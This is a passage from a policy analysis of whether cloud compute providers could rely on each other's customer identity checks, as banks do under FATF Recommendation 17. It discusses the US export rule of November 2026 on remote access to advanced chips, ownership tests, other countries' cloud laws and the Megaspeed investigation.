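Despite the wording, this differs from reliance in FATF's sense, because a program is a set of procedures. A reseller that adopted Amazon's would know how to check the X-ray company, but would remain responsible for establishing who the company and its owners were. The permission also doesn't fit provider A's situation. It lets the firm that deals with the customer adopt the program of its larger supplier, whereas A is the supplier and wants to use the findings of the firm that deals with the customer.

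The proposal would have required American providers to enforce conditions on their foreign resellers. If A were American and B Canadian, A would have had to ensure that B kept a written identification program meeting the US minimum standards and verified its foreign customers. If the Commerce Department asked for a copy of B's program, A would have had ten days to supply it. If A received evidence that B was not running a proper program, A would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

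The bureau had no direct authority over B, a Canadian company with no presence in the United States, so it proposed to extend American rules abroad by having A enforce them through its contract with B. EU law also uses a contract to bind the Toronto bank, but it requires the Paris bank to assess Canadian law and supervision as well. The American proposal had no procedure for recognizing a foreign country's rules as adequate, so B would have needed a program that met the US standard even if Canada had passed a stricter law and supervised companies closely.

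The exemption procedure came closest to recognition, because A could have applied for an exemption on B's behalf, but the Secretary would have judged B's security program rather than Canadian law.

However, a reseller's location could count against it. If many people in one country offered or obtained American cloud services that hackers then used, the Secretary could forbid or restrict accounts for people there. The US Treasury has a comparable power over foreign banks and countries under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. Both powers can restrict a country's access, but neither allows others to rely on its firms' customer checks because the country has a good record.

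The arrangement resembles correspondent banking more than reliance. A would have checked B, B would have checked the X-ray company, and A would ordinarily not have received the results. However, B, as a foreign reseller, would have had to report each foreign customer that used the American service to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, and A would have passed the report to the government. The Nairobi bank in the earlier example has its own banking supervisor, but only A would have been watching B.

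If several countries copied the American approach, a reseller that bought capacity in five of them might need five identification programs for the same customers. Recognizing foreign checks is partly meant to avoid this duplication.

### What companies objected to in 2021

The bureau had asked for comments in September 2021, before it had any instructions about AI, and received 21. Many supported record keeping, and commenters generally accepted that providers should verify customers, but several objections concerned whether the checks would work and what they would cost.

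Some commenters thought the rules would fail because capable hackers can get past identity checks. Most expected the rules to be a burden and wanted the department to weigh that burden against the security benefit. Others asked for a risk-based approach, which the bureau largely adopted. Commenters also worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law, and about negotiations with other governments over the flow of data.

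Some predicted that the power to restrict whole countries or particular foreigners would lead customers to move to cloud companies based elsewhere. This is the strongest of the commercial objections, because an American identity rule could drive away the foreign customers whose identities the government wanted to know, unless other countries had similar rules. The objection is weaker for customers who need the largest AI clusters, which few companies could supply in 2021 or 2026, than for a hacker who needs one small server.

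Commenters also argued that the rules should not cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies, since the president's order had not covered them, and the bureau agreed. A US company's Irish subsidiary, for example, would not have counted as a US provider, but it could have been a foreign reseller if it bought capacity from its parent to resell.

Providers commented that they had no uniform set of information that they collected before opening an account, but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Those comments are five years old, and a company ordering thousands of AI chips will have discussed its order with the sales department in more detail. Still, provider B may not have a bank-style file on its customer, even though keeping one would be prudent.

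### What remains of the proposal

The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, issued on January 19, 2021, required identity checks for foreign customers of US providers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction on which the reseller rules were expressly based.

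Order 13984 survived and mentions foreign "sub-lessees" of cloud services, so the bureau could try to rebuild some of the reseller rules on it. The bureau would have to make a new legal argument for doing so, and the companies that complained about foreign subsidiaries in 2021 would presumably dispute it.

The bureau appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, nearly three years after the proposal. A proposed rule isn't binding, so American cloud providers still have no general legal duty to verify their customers. A foreign provider that wanted to rely on an American provider's checks under a FATF-style rule would have to look for some other duty requiring those checks.

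### From the 2009 opinion to the rule of November 2026

For a long time, export controls imposed no such duty either. The bureau advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A customer in Shanghai can log in to a computer in Kuala Lumpur without anyone shipping the chips. A company that needed a license to buy the chips could therefore often rent them without one, though other controls could still apply, for example if the user was working on weapons.

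The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that opening on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once although the bureau is taking comments and may revise it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. The stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.)

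The rule regulates the chip rather than the cloud service. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring an advanced AI chip to get a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use it to provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

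The license requirement continues to apply after a chip's first sale. If a data center in Malaysia bought chips for local customers and later begins renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license then. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this is true even if that firm had no part in the original export. The requirement also applies if the chip is built into a foreign-made server. The 2026 rule therefore covers foreign companies through the American technology in the machines they own, while the 2024 proposal would have covered them through their contracts with American companies.

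#### How many chips the threshold allows

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

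The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s, or about 333 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, which each have a TPP of around 36,000. Nvidia's published speeds for the newer Rubin chip imply that roughly 60 to 90 of them would reach the threshold. The number will continue to fall as chips improve, unless the bureau raises the threshold.

Provider A's 1,000 chips would total 15.8 million TPP if they were H100s, so this one customer could put A over the limit. Seven hundred H100s would total 11.1 million, which is under the limit. TPP measures speed, not total work, so on its face the rule treats a customer with 1,000 H100s for a week as significant but not one with 700 for two years. Under Egan and Heim's proposed threshold, a total number of operations, the second customer would have ranked higher.

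A provider also can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and work as one. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese and other covered customers from the rest.

It describes the threshold as an aggregate, which suggests that all covered customers may have to be counted together, although it encourages companies to comment on this point. If so, a reseller may be unable to tell whether the threshold has been reached. Suppose two resellers each rent 500 H100s from provider A for a Chinese client. Each reseller sees only 7.9 million TPP and could honestly report that its client is below the limit. Only A can discover that the total is 15.8 million, and only if both resellers tell it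 where their clients are based. A bank that relies on two introducers to identify its customers doesn't have to calculate a similar total.

#### The headquarters test

The bureau introduced the headquarters test for advanced chips on November 17, 2023, so that a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by having a subsidiary elsewhere buy the chips. After the bureau abandoned a broader set of chip rules in May 2025, companies were unsure whether the test still applied. On May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that it did, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reports. The November 2026 rule extends the test from buying chips to renting them.

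Section 744.24 depends on the location of the company and its ultimate parent, unlike a bank's beneficial ownership check. If the investor who owns 30 percent of the X-ray company lived in Shanghai, a bank would record the investor as a beneficial owner. For the export license, a 30 percent stake would not normally make the investor's holding company the parent, so the X-ray company would probably not count as Chinese. If a Shenzhen company then bought the whole firm, the firm would count as Chinese from that day, even if it kept the same staff in the same Toronto office.

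Provider A still can't ignore the investor, because the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the covered countries. This expectation is broader than the headquarters test and sets no minimum percentage. A 30 percent stake might be a reason to ask who really runs the company.

#### What "knowledge" means

In export law, knowledge includes both actual knowledge and awareness that something is very probably true. Officials can infer such awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The bureau used much the same definition in its 2024 proposal.

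If provider B tells A that the final customer is a Toronto company, but the customer's engineers log in from Shenzhen every morning and a Shenzhen company pays the bills, A can't safely rely on what B said. The customer may not be Chinese, but A has good reason to ask. Telling B never to name its customers would make matters worse, because it would look like deliberate avoidance.

#### Data centers that already have Chinese customers

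Some data centers were already supplying covered companies above the threshold when the rule came out. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company even without a fine, because its hardware will soon be outdated if it can't buy new chips.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Morrison Foerster says the scope of the 90-day provision and its connection with this exemption need further discussion. It also calls some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", which is understandable because the bureau had spent years advising that cloud computing was outside its regulations.

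### Whether the export rule accepts another firm's check

The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers as part of complying. This is closer to a customer identification duty than anything else now in force for American chips. But the summary containing the phrase does not specify which documents to collect, how to verify customers or how long to keep records. It also mentions no procedure like Recommendation 17 for one provider to adopt another's findings, and no agency to approve foreign providers' checks.

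B's file is still useful to A, which has to show what it knew and whether it had ignored warning signs. A certified register extract from B, a chart of the X-ray company's owners and a promise to report changes would all be good evidence that A had taken care. If a clever forgery had fooled B, and nothing else looked wrong, A could reasonably argue that it had no knowledge of a Chinese parent. In banking terms, A would be using B's work as evidence in its own check, not as a substitute for it.

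A could face less liability than the Paris bank, which retains liability, and have protection closer to that of American banks. But unlike a US bank, which can confirm that it meets the conditions for protection before it opens the account, a cloud provider has to guess how much checking an official will later consider robust.

The export rule does not require B to have a supervisor either. A careful but unsupervised reseller in London and a supervised one in Mumbai could supply equally good evidence, but the London reseller would not qualify under Recommendation 17 because it has no supervisor.

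In an earlier licensing policy, the bureau made a foreign company's customer checks a condition of sale. The policy, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, covers exports of certain AI chips to China and Macau. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. The license applicant must also give the US government a list of remote users connected with eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The United States is therefore willing to let a Chinese company's customer checks help enforce American law, but it does so one license at a time and without finding that Chinese regulation is equivalent to its own.

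### Licenses by country

The November rule also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American-owned data center in Malaysia may therefore get chips without a license when a Malaysian-owned one cannot, although Malaysian law applies equally to both.

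The EU's exception for a bank's own subsidiaries in listed countries also favors companies because of their parent, but it adds conditions on group rules and supervision. According to the bureau's summary, the American exception depends on the parent's location and on reporting.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, such as import restrictions, a lower status under US export controls or new license requirements. These threats give governments a reason to act, much as FATF's grey list does. But there is no equivalent of FATF's 40 Recommendations for supervising cloud companies, so Malaysia would have trouble knowing what law to pass to get off the American list.

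### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress want to regulate the cloud service itself. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the law behind the export regulations so that the government could control a foreign person's use of an American chip over the internet, as well as the chip's physical movement. The bureau could then require a license even when no hardware is exported or transferred.

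The House passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. That version appears to have still been waiting in the Senate in early December, and unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse.

Passing the bill would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule, especially if a company cited the 2009 opinion to challenge it. The bill would do less to support reliance on foreign customer checks, because it gives the government power to control remote access but does not set out how a provider must identify customers or whose checks count.

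### Cloud identification duties in other countries

India and China already require cloud providers to identify their customers. The EU, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia regulate cloud companies in other ways but appear to impose no general duty to identify customers. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Must cloud providers verify customers? | Main authority | Is another firm's check accepted? |
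|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, including ownership and purpose | CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team | No express provision |
| China | Yes, real identity | Industry ministry, internet regulator and police | A state digital identity can be used; no general rule for another firm's check |
| EU | No general duty | National cybersecurity authorities, for security | No duty for which to rely on one |
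| UK | No general duty | Data protection regulator, for security | No duty for which to rely on one |
| Singapore | No general duty | Cyber Security Agency, for security | No duty for which to rely on one |
| Malaysia | No general duty | Communications regulator, for licensing | No duty for which to rely on one |

India's rule is the closest to those for banks. CERT-In issued it in April 2022, and it covers data centers, cloud companies, and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs). They must record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, the dates of service, the IP addresses, the customer's purpose for hiring the service and its "ownership pattern", and keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. Several VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than comply, which supports American commenters' 2021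 prediction that identity rules would drive business away. But a VPN server is much easier to move than a large AI cluster.

An Indian provider that followed the rule would have most of what provider A needs to know about the X-ray company. The weak point is supervision. CERT-In primarily responds to cyberattacks. It can demand information, and disobeying it is an offense, but that is different from regularly visiting providers and checking customer files, as a bank supervisor would.

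China has required real-name registration for many internet services since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, expressly covers cloud services and server hosting. A provider must obtain the customer's real identity and refuse service to anyone who won't give it, but the law does not require the ownership chart or statement of purpose that a bank would want. Since July 2025, people can also prove their identity online with a state-issued credential, and a platform that accepts it relies on a government database rather than another company's customer check.

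The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. It also requires verification of some customer data, but only for people who register internet domain names. A cloud company in Dublin may therefore have a supervisor that inspects its defenses against hackers but has no power to ask whether it knows who rents its chips. Confirming that the company is regulated would not show that its customer checks are supervised.

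Recent proposals in the EU, Britain and Singapore would change little, because none appears to include a general duty to identify cloud customers. All three address attacks and outages. The European Commission's January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act mostly covers certification and risky technology suppliers. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends security duties to data centers and to companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Singapore has planned a Digital Infrastructure Act to make large cloud and data center services more resilient.

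Malaysia has licensed cloud providers since 2022 and has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025. The permit helps officials find out when chips leave the country, but not when a Chinese company rents chips that stay in Malaysia.

### Which countries could recognize each other's checks

The United States and the six jurisdictions in the table form 21 possible pairs. In 20 of them, at least one side has no general duty for cloud providers to verify customers, so those pairs fail regardless of the quality of the rules.

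Reliance between cloud providers fails differently depending on which one lacks a duty to identify customers. If provider A is Indian and provider B is British, A must identify its customer, but B had no legal obligation to make the check that A wants to use. If A is British and B is Indian, B has the duty and should have the customer's file, but A has no required check for B's to replace. A may still ask for B's file and decide to trust it, and no equivalence test applies.

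The remaining pair is India and China. Indian law requires more customer information, so a good Indian file could meet a Chinese provider's needs. A Chinese file would be insufficient for an Indian provider because it might contain neither ownership nor purpose. Recognition could therefore make sense only for Chinese providers relying on Indian checks. But neither country has a rule that lets a cloud provider rely on a foreign provider's checks, and neither has declared the other's supervision acceptable. China's data laws also restrict sending personal data abroad and forbid handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval, so an Indian provider might be unable to get the evidence when CERT-In asked for it.

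No pair therefore meets banking law's equivalence condition. India would be the easiest of the seven to bring up to that standard because its providers already have to collect the right information and keep it long enough, but it would need to show that somebody inspects those providers.

The difference between countries already matters, though less, for an American provider subject to the November rule. A reseller in Mumbai should be able to produce its customer's ownership pattern, because Indian law requires it to have that information. A reseller in London may have only an email address and a card number, unless the American provider's contract required more before the customer signed up.

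## What an identity check can establish about a compute customer

Even if providers A and B were in countries with identical, well-enforced laws on cloud customers, A could rely on B's check of the X-ray company only if the check covered what A needed to know. A company's name and owners usually stay the same for years, so one firm can look them up and another can use the result, but the work a customer runs on rented chips can change within hours.

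### Six facts about the X-ray company

Recommendation 17 lets a firm rely on another firm's records for elements (a) to (c) of customer due diligence, but the firm must carry out element (d), monitoring, itself. The table uses the same rule to sort six facts that a compute provider might need about customer C.

| Fact about C | Element | Could A rely on B for it? | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
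| Legal identity | (a) | Yes | B, and A once it knows C's name |
| Beneficial owner | (b) | Yes | B, if C discloses it; A mostly through B |
| Headquarters and ultimate parent | Partly (a), partly (b) | Yes, as of the day of the check | B, from C's ownership chart; A mostly through B |
| Stated purpose | (c) | Yes | B, by asking C |
| Actual workload | (d) | No | C fully; A and B in outline |
| Total computing power used | (d) | No | Only C |

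Recommendation 10 does not separately require banks to identify a customer's headquarters. But FATF's interpretive note calls for a company's main place of business if it differs from the registered office, and banks have to understand who owns and controls a customer. A good file will therefore usually show where the company is headquartered, even though B collected the information for a different reason.

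Relying on another firm's check of a customer's purpose works better here than in banking, where each new account has its own purpose. C rents all 4,000 chips from B, so when B asks what they are for, C's answer also covers the 1,000 that belong to A. B only has to record which chips are used for which job.

Monitoring also differs from banking, because the relying firm no longer has the fullest view of the customer's activity. B bills C for 4,000 chips, while A sees activity on 1,000. If A had to do its own monitoring, as a bank does, it could monitor only a quarter of what B can see.

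An ownership check is less likely to go out of date during a short compute rental than over the life of a bank account. A company may keep a bank account for twenty years, during which its owners can change several times. A customer that rents chips for 2,000 hours is finished in twelve weeks, so an ownership chart from the first day will probably still be right on the last. With a long lease, a provider has the same problem as a bank, because the customer's owners may change after the check.

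Applying the American export rule of November 2026 requires facts about both who the customer is and how it uses the computing power. B's file could show where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but not how much computing power the customer gets or whether the work is an exempt recommender system, since both depend on use. The rule also covers computing power that a data center supplies "directly or indirectly", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, so identifying B alone is not enough for A.

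### The beneficial owner and the ultimate parent

Because a bank looks for people and the export rule looks for a parent company, the two tests can disagree about the same customer. Take a robotics company in Singapore with these owners:

```
Public shareholders, none with more than 5%
        |
        | 100%
        v
Parent company, headquartered in Shenzhen
        |
        | 100%
        v
Holding company,              Four founders,
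Singapore                     all living in Singapore
        |                             |
        | 60%                         | 10% each
        v                             v
        Robotics company, Singapore
```

The largest public shareholder owns at most 5 percent of the parent, which owns 60 percent of the robotics company through the holding company. That gives the shareholder an indirect stake of at most 3 percent (0.05 × 0.60). Each founder has 10 percent. Nobody reaches 25 percent, so a firm applying that test finds no beneficial owner by shareholding. If nobody controls the company in some other way, FATF tells banks to identify the senior manager instead. Here that is a chief executive who lives in Singapore, and the finished file may contain no Chinese name.

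The parent test gives the opposite result. The Shenzhen company owns a majority of the robotics company, and nobody owns a majority of the Shenzhen company, so the robotics company's ultimate parent is in China. Its computing power therefore needs a license if it exceeds the threshold.

Suppose that one person living in Shanghai is the sole direct owner of a software company with its headquarters and staff in Toronto. The beneficial owner test identifies that person. The parent test seems to miss the link to Shanghai, because the owner is a person rather than a parent company and the headquarters are in Canada. The bureau would still expect a data center to investigate who controls the company, but the wording of the license requirement does not clearly cover this case.

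If B kept only the names of beneficial owners, A could draw the wrong conclusion about either company. A needs the whole ownership chart, including the intermediate companies that a bank looks through to identify a person. B has probably drawn this chart already, since it can't find the owners without it, but a summary listing only the owners' names would omit those intermediate companies.

An extract from a company register doesn't establish where the company has its headquarters. Alibaba, for example, has its headquarters in Hangzhou, but its listed parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

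### One customer and three providers

Customers often rent from several providers at once, because one has run out of chips or another is cheaper. Suppose C rents from providers D and E as well as B, and uses all the chips for 2,000 hours. As before, each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. The last column compares the totals with 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order on AI. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) supported that figure as a starting point.

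| Provider | Chips C uses | Most operations possible | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (including A's 1,000 chips) | 4,000 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 29% |
| D | 5,000 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| E | 6,000 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 43% |
| Total | 15,000 | 1.08 × 10^26 | 108% |

A warning at 50 percent of the threshold would not go off at any of the three, although together they could supply more than the threshold. A sees only 7 percent. Even if all four had perfect files on C's identity, ownership and purpose, none of those files would contain the total.

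Adding up the providers' figures can also count the same chips twice. If A and B each reported C's use to a government, A's 1,000 chips would appear in both figures and the total would come to 115 percent. To avoid this, someone would have to know that A's chips were part of B's figure. Even a correct total wouldn't show whether C had trained one very large model or run three unrelated projects.

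Heim and Egan suggested to the Commerce Department in December 2023 that providers use private set intersection to find customers who spread their work like this. The technique would let providers compare customers approaching the threshold without showing each other their customer lists. In a common version, B and D each use their own secret key to turn their customers' registration numbers into codes. They swap codes, and each applies its key to the codes it receives. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code on each. Neither company can identify the other's remaining customers from their codes.

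The technique finds only the customers that providers list. If providers list those above 50 percent of the threshold, all the lists in the example are empty. Listing customers above 25 percent would identify C, but providers would also have to compare more customers who have done nothing unusual. The technique also requires registration numbers to match. If C signed up with E through an American subsidiary, E's list would contain a different number, and the providers would need an ownership chart to connect the two.

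Heim and Egan also wanted the department to collect figures every six months on how much computing power American providers were supplying to each region. Officials could then treat a jump in small orders from one country as an early warning and look more closely there, though the figures would not identify the customer.

The export threshold adds up chip speeds across linked data centers, so a provider also has to know how the customer's sites are connected. If C used chips at three companies, their speeds might have to be added together when the sites worked as one, but not when they were unconnected and did separate jobs. C's engineers would know whether the sites were working together, but a provider looking at one site might not.

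### How banks handle split payments

Someone with $27,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 at each of three American banks. No deposit is above $10,000, so none triggers the automatic report, even if each bank knows exactly who the customer is.

The problem is manageable within one bank. American rules require a bank to total the cash deposited in one business day if it knows the deposits are by or for the same person. Splitting deposits to avoid triggering a report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally, and a bank that suspects it can report the customer at lower amounts. All these reports go to FinCEN, where an analyst can compare those from different banks.

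Banks can also ask each other about customers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American institutions from liability if they meet its conditions when voluntarily sharing information about suspected money laundering. Under section 314(a), FinCEN can send the names of suspects to thousands of institutions, which search their records and reply if they find a match. In April 2024 Singapore's central bank opened a platform called COSMIC, on which six large banks share information about customers who show certain warning signs.

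In these arrangements, banks use the identity file from the account opening to ask others about the right person, because they accept that one institution can't see the whole pattern. Cloud companies have no counterpart to FinCEN that collects reports on customers from all of them. Heim and Egan thought that one-way reporting to the government could also ease the antitrust problem with companies sharing information directly.

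Money is also easier to trace than computing, because a transfer between two banks appears in the records of both, whereas a job on D's chips leaves no record at E. The firm best placed to notice that C has three providers may be C's bank. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, C's 30 million chip-hours would cost $60 million. The bank would see the payments to B, D and E, but it has no duty to work out how many chips they bought.

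### Observing the work without reading the data

Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could probably use bills and basic technical data to develop ways to tell training a model from running a finished one, and to calculate how much computing power a job had used. But providers would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data a model was learning from, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

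Electricity use is a good example of what an operator can observe from outside a customer's workload. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes how tens of thousands of chips training one model all calculate at the same time, then all stop to exchange results. The chips draw much less power during the exchange, so the whole building's power demand swings up and down with every training step. When models answer users' questions, power demand tends to follow the users' busy and quiet hours instead. An operator could notice the difference from its power meters.

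That paper was about removing the swings, though, because they can damage the electricity grid. A data center that smooths its power use to protect the grid also makes training harder to recognize.

Other changes in how developers train models also make training harder to recognize. Heavy traffic between chips is one of the usual signs of training, and one reason developers keep a training run in one place. But Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, trained models with billions of parameters while cutting the bandwidth needed between groups of chips to about a hundredth. Much training now also consists of having a model produce answers and learn from their grades. While the model produces the answers, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers.

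*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines a more demanding version of the problem, in which governments want proof that other governments' developers are keeping to agreed rules. It describes six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. It says the approaches could eventually work together, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. A cloud provider has an easier task because it owns the building and can write its own contract, but it can't assume that a finished tool already exists.

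Accurate observations can still mislead a provider that sees only part of a project. Provider A would correctly conclude that customer C's work on A's 1,000 chips was not training, but would not know about C's training on provider B's chips.

To decide whether the exemption for recommender systems applies, the provider would need to know what kind of system C is training. A tool that only separates training from everyday use can't show this, because training a system that suggests shoes and training one that writes software are both training. The provider would start with C's statement of purpose and then have to look for signs that it was false.

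### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers with Nvidia chips, illustrates these gaps. American officials suspect that it may have helped restricted chips reach China. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and American officials made an in-person check in Singapore with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

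In late November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. The department cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026), but did not state in the listing that any diversion had taken place. It will deny licenses by default, which is close to the ban described in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026).

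Megaspeed denies the allegation that it sent chips to China. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. Nvidia has called the claims "debunked", though it has a stake in the matter because it sold Megaspeed the chips. Singapore is separately investigating the company over suspected corporate fraud and misrepresentation involving suppliers.

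Nobody appears to have published the checks that Megaspeed made on its own customers. A provider that relied on them would have received, at best, a list of correctly identified companies with their owners and stated purposes. The provider would have had to count the chips to find out whether any had been smuggled to China, because someone who buys a smuggled chip doesn't sign up as a cloud customer and so wouldn't be on the list.

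CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance with export controls. A count can establish that the chips are in the building, but not who logs in to them.

The customer file would have been more useful if the worry was about remote use by Chinese companies. Before the November 2026 rule, a cloud company had less reason to hide such customers, and an honest file might have named them. But the relying provider would have had trouble telling whether the file was honest or worthless, because the firm under suspicion had written it.

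ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, which the US government disclosed in a statement in November 2026. Another provider could also have kept trusting Megaspeed's checks for about seventeen months without official word of the most useful news, that Megaspeed's main chip supplier had stopped doing business with it.

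ChinaTechNews describes another of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba's shares are widely held, so a search for anyone who owns at least 25 percent of Apex would probably find nobody, but the parent test would identify Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou.

### Uses that remain for the identity file

An identity check can be useful even if it doesn't reveal what a customer is doing. The Entity List is a list of names, so once the seven companies were on it, a provider that had recorded its customers' legal names could search for them in minutes, without knowing anything about their workloads. Heim and Egan had recommended in 2023 that the United States start by refusing large amounts of computing power to companies on that list, rather than to whole countries. To enforce a policy of that kind, a provider mostly needs reliable customer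 names.

Checking for financial sanctions also requires the ownership chart. The US Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned people together own half of it or more. If three of them own 20 percent each, the company counts as sanctioned because their combined share is 60 percent, but none of the three would appear in a file that recorded only shareholders with 25 percent or more. Another firm's file can be used for this check if that firm recorded the smaller shareholders too.

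Knowing a customer's identity also helps investigators, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal recognized. If someone used one of A's 1,000 chips in an attack, A could refer the police to B, and B could identify C, along with C's founder and the investor.

Even calculating a customer's total computing power across several providers requires knowing who the customer is. B, D and E can each measure how much they supply, but no one can add the three figures together without first establishing that the three customers are the same company.

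## How reliance between cloud providers could be designed

Provider A has good reasons to want B's file on the X-ray company, even though the file can't show what the company does with its chips. But A needs a rule that lets it use the file in place of its own check. Cloud law in the United States, the EU, Britain, India, China, Singapore and Malaysia appears to contain no such rule, so the rule that banks use is the natural place to start.

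### Recommendation 17 applied to providers A and B

Imagine that A's country makes A identify everyone who uses a large number of its chips. The new law copies Recommendation 17, with "compute provider" in place of "financial institution". A would then be responsible for any mistake in B's check of customer C, the X-ray company, and would have to meet these conditions:

| Condition | What A needs from B | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
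|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance for opening checks only | C's identity, ownership chart, headquarters and purpose | B's file, if B made one | A legal duty on B in most countries |
| Information immediately | These findings before C's work reaches A's chips | Whatever A's contract with B requires | A common list of facts to send |
| Copies without delay | Register extracts and identity evidence on request | A five-year retention rule in India, contracts elsewhere | Retention rules in most countries, and clearance under data law |
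| Supervision | Proof that an authority inspects B's customer checks | Security regulators, and occasional visits by export officials | Routine inspection of customer files |
| Country risk | The location of B and its records | FATF's lists for finance, and a US list for chip diversion | Any assessment of how countries supervise cloud customer checks |
| A's own monitoring | A record of which of A's chips C uses | A's view of its own 1,000 chips | A view of B's other 3,000 |

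The requirement that A obtain B's findings "immediately" is harder to meet here than in banking. B might send C's work to A's chips only when its own are full, and software can do this within minutes, leaving A no time to ask about C. B would therefore have to give A its findings on C, and on every other large customer whose work it might send to A, when each signs up. A would then learn the names of some customers that never use its chips.

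A's contract with B can supply much of what the law lacks by requiring B to make the checks, keep the evidence for five years and report changes. But it can't create a supervisor, so Recommendation 17 can't be transferred directly to cloud providers.

FATF also accepts firms that are "monitored", which allows bar associations to oversee lawyers. A cloud industry body might oversee providers in the same way if it inspected its members' customer files. However, a bar association can usually stop a lawyer from practicing, while a cloud company that lost its membership could still rent out chips. The industry body would have comparable power only if governments tied membership to something providers need, such as licenses to buy chips.

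Provider A couldn't use the American list of Malaysia and four other countries to fill the gap on country risk, because that list is about chip diversion. A country could be good at preventing chip diversion but never inspect customer files, or the reverse.

### Whether a reseller is an agent, a relied-upon firm or a respondent

B signed up C for its own reasons and follows its own procedures, so it isn't A's agent. Some resellers are agents, such as a sales partner that signs customers up to A's terms and collects documents on A's form. A would be responsible for that partner's work as if its own staff had done it, and wouldn't need a reliance rule or a foreign supervisor.

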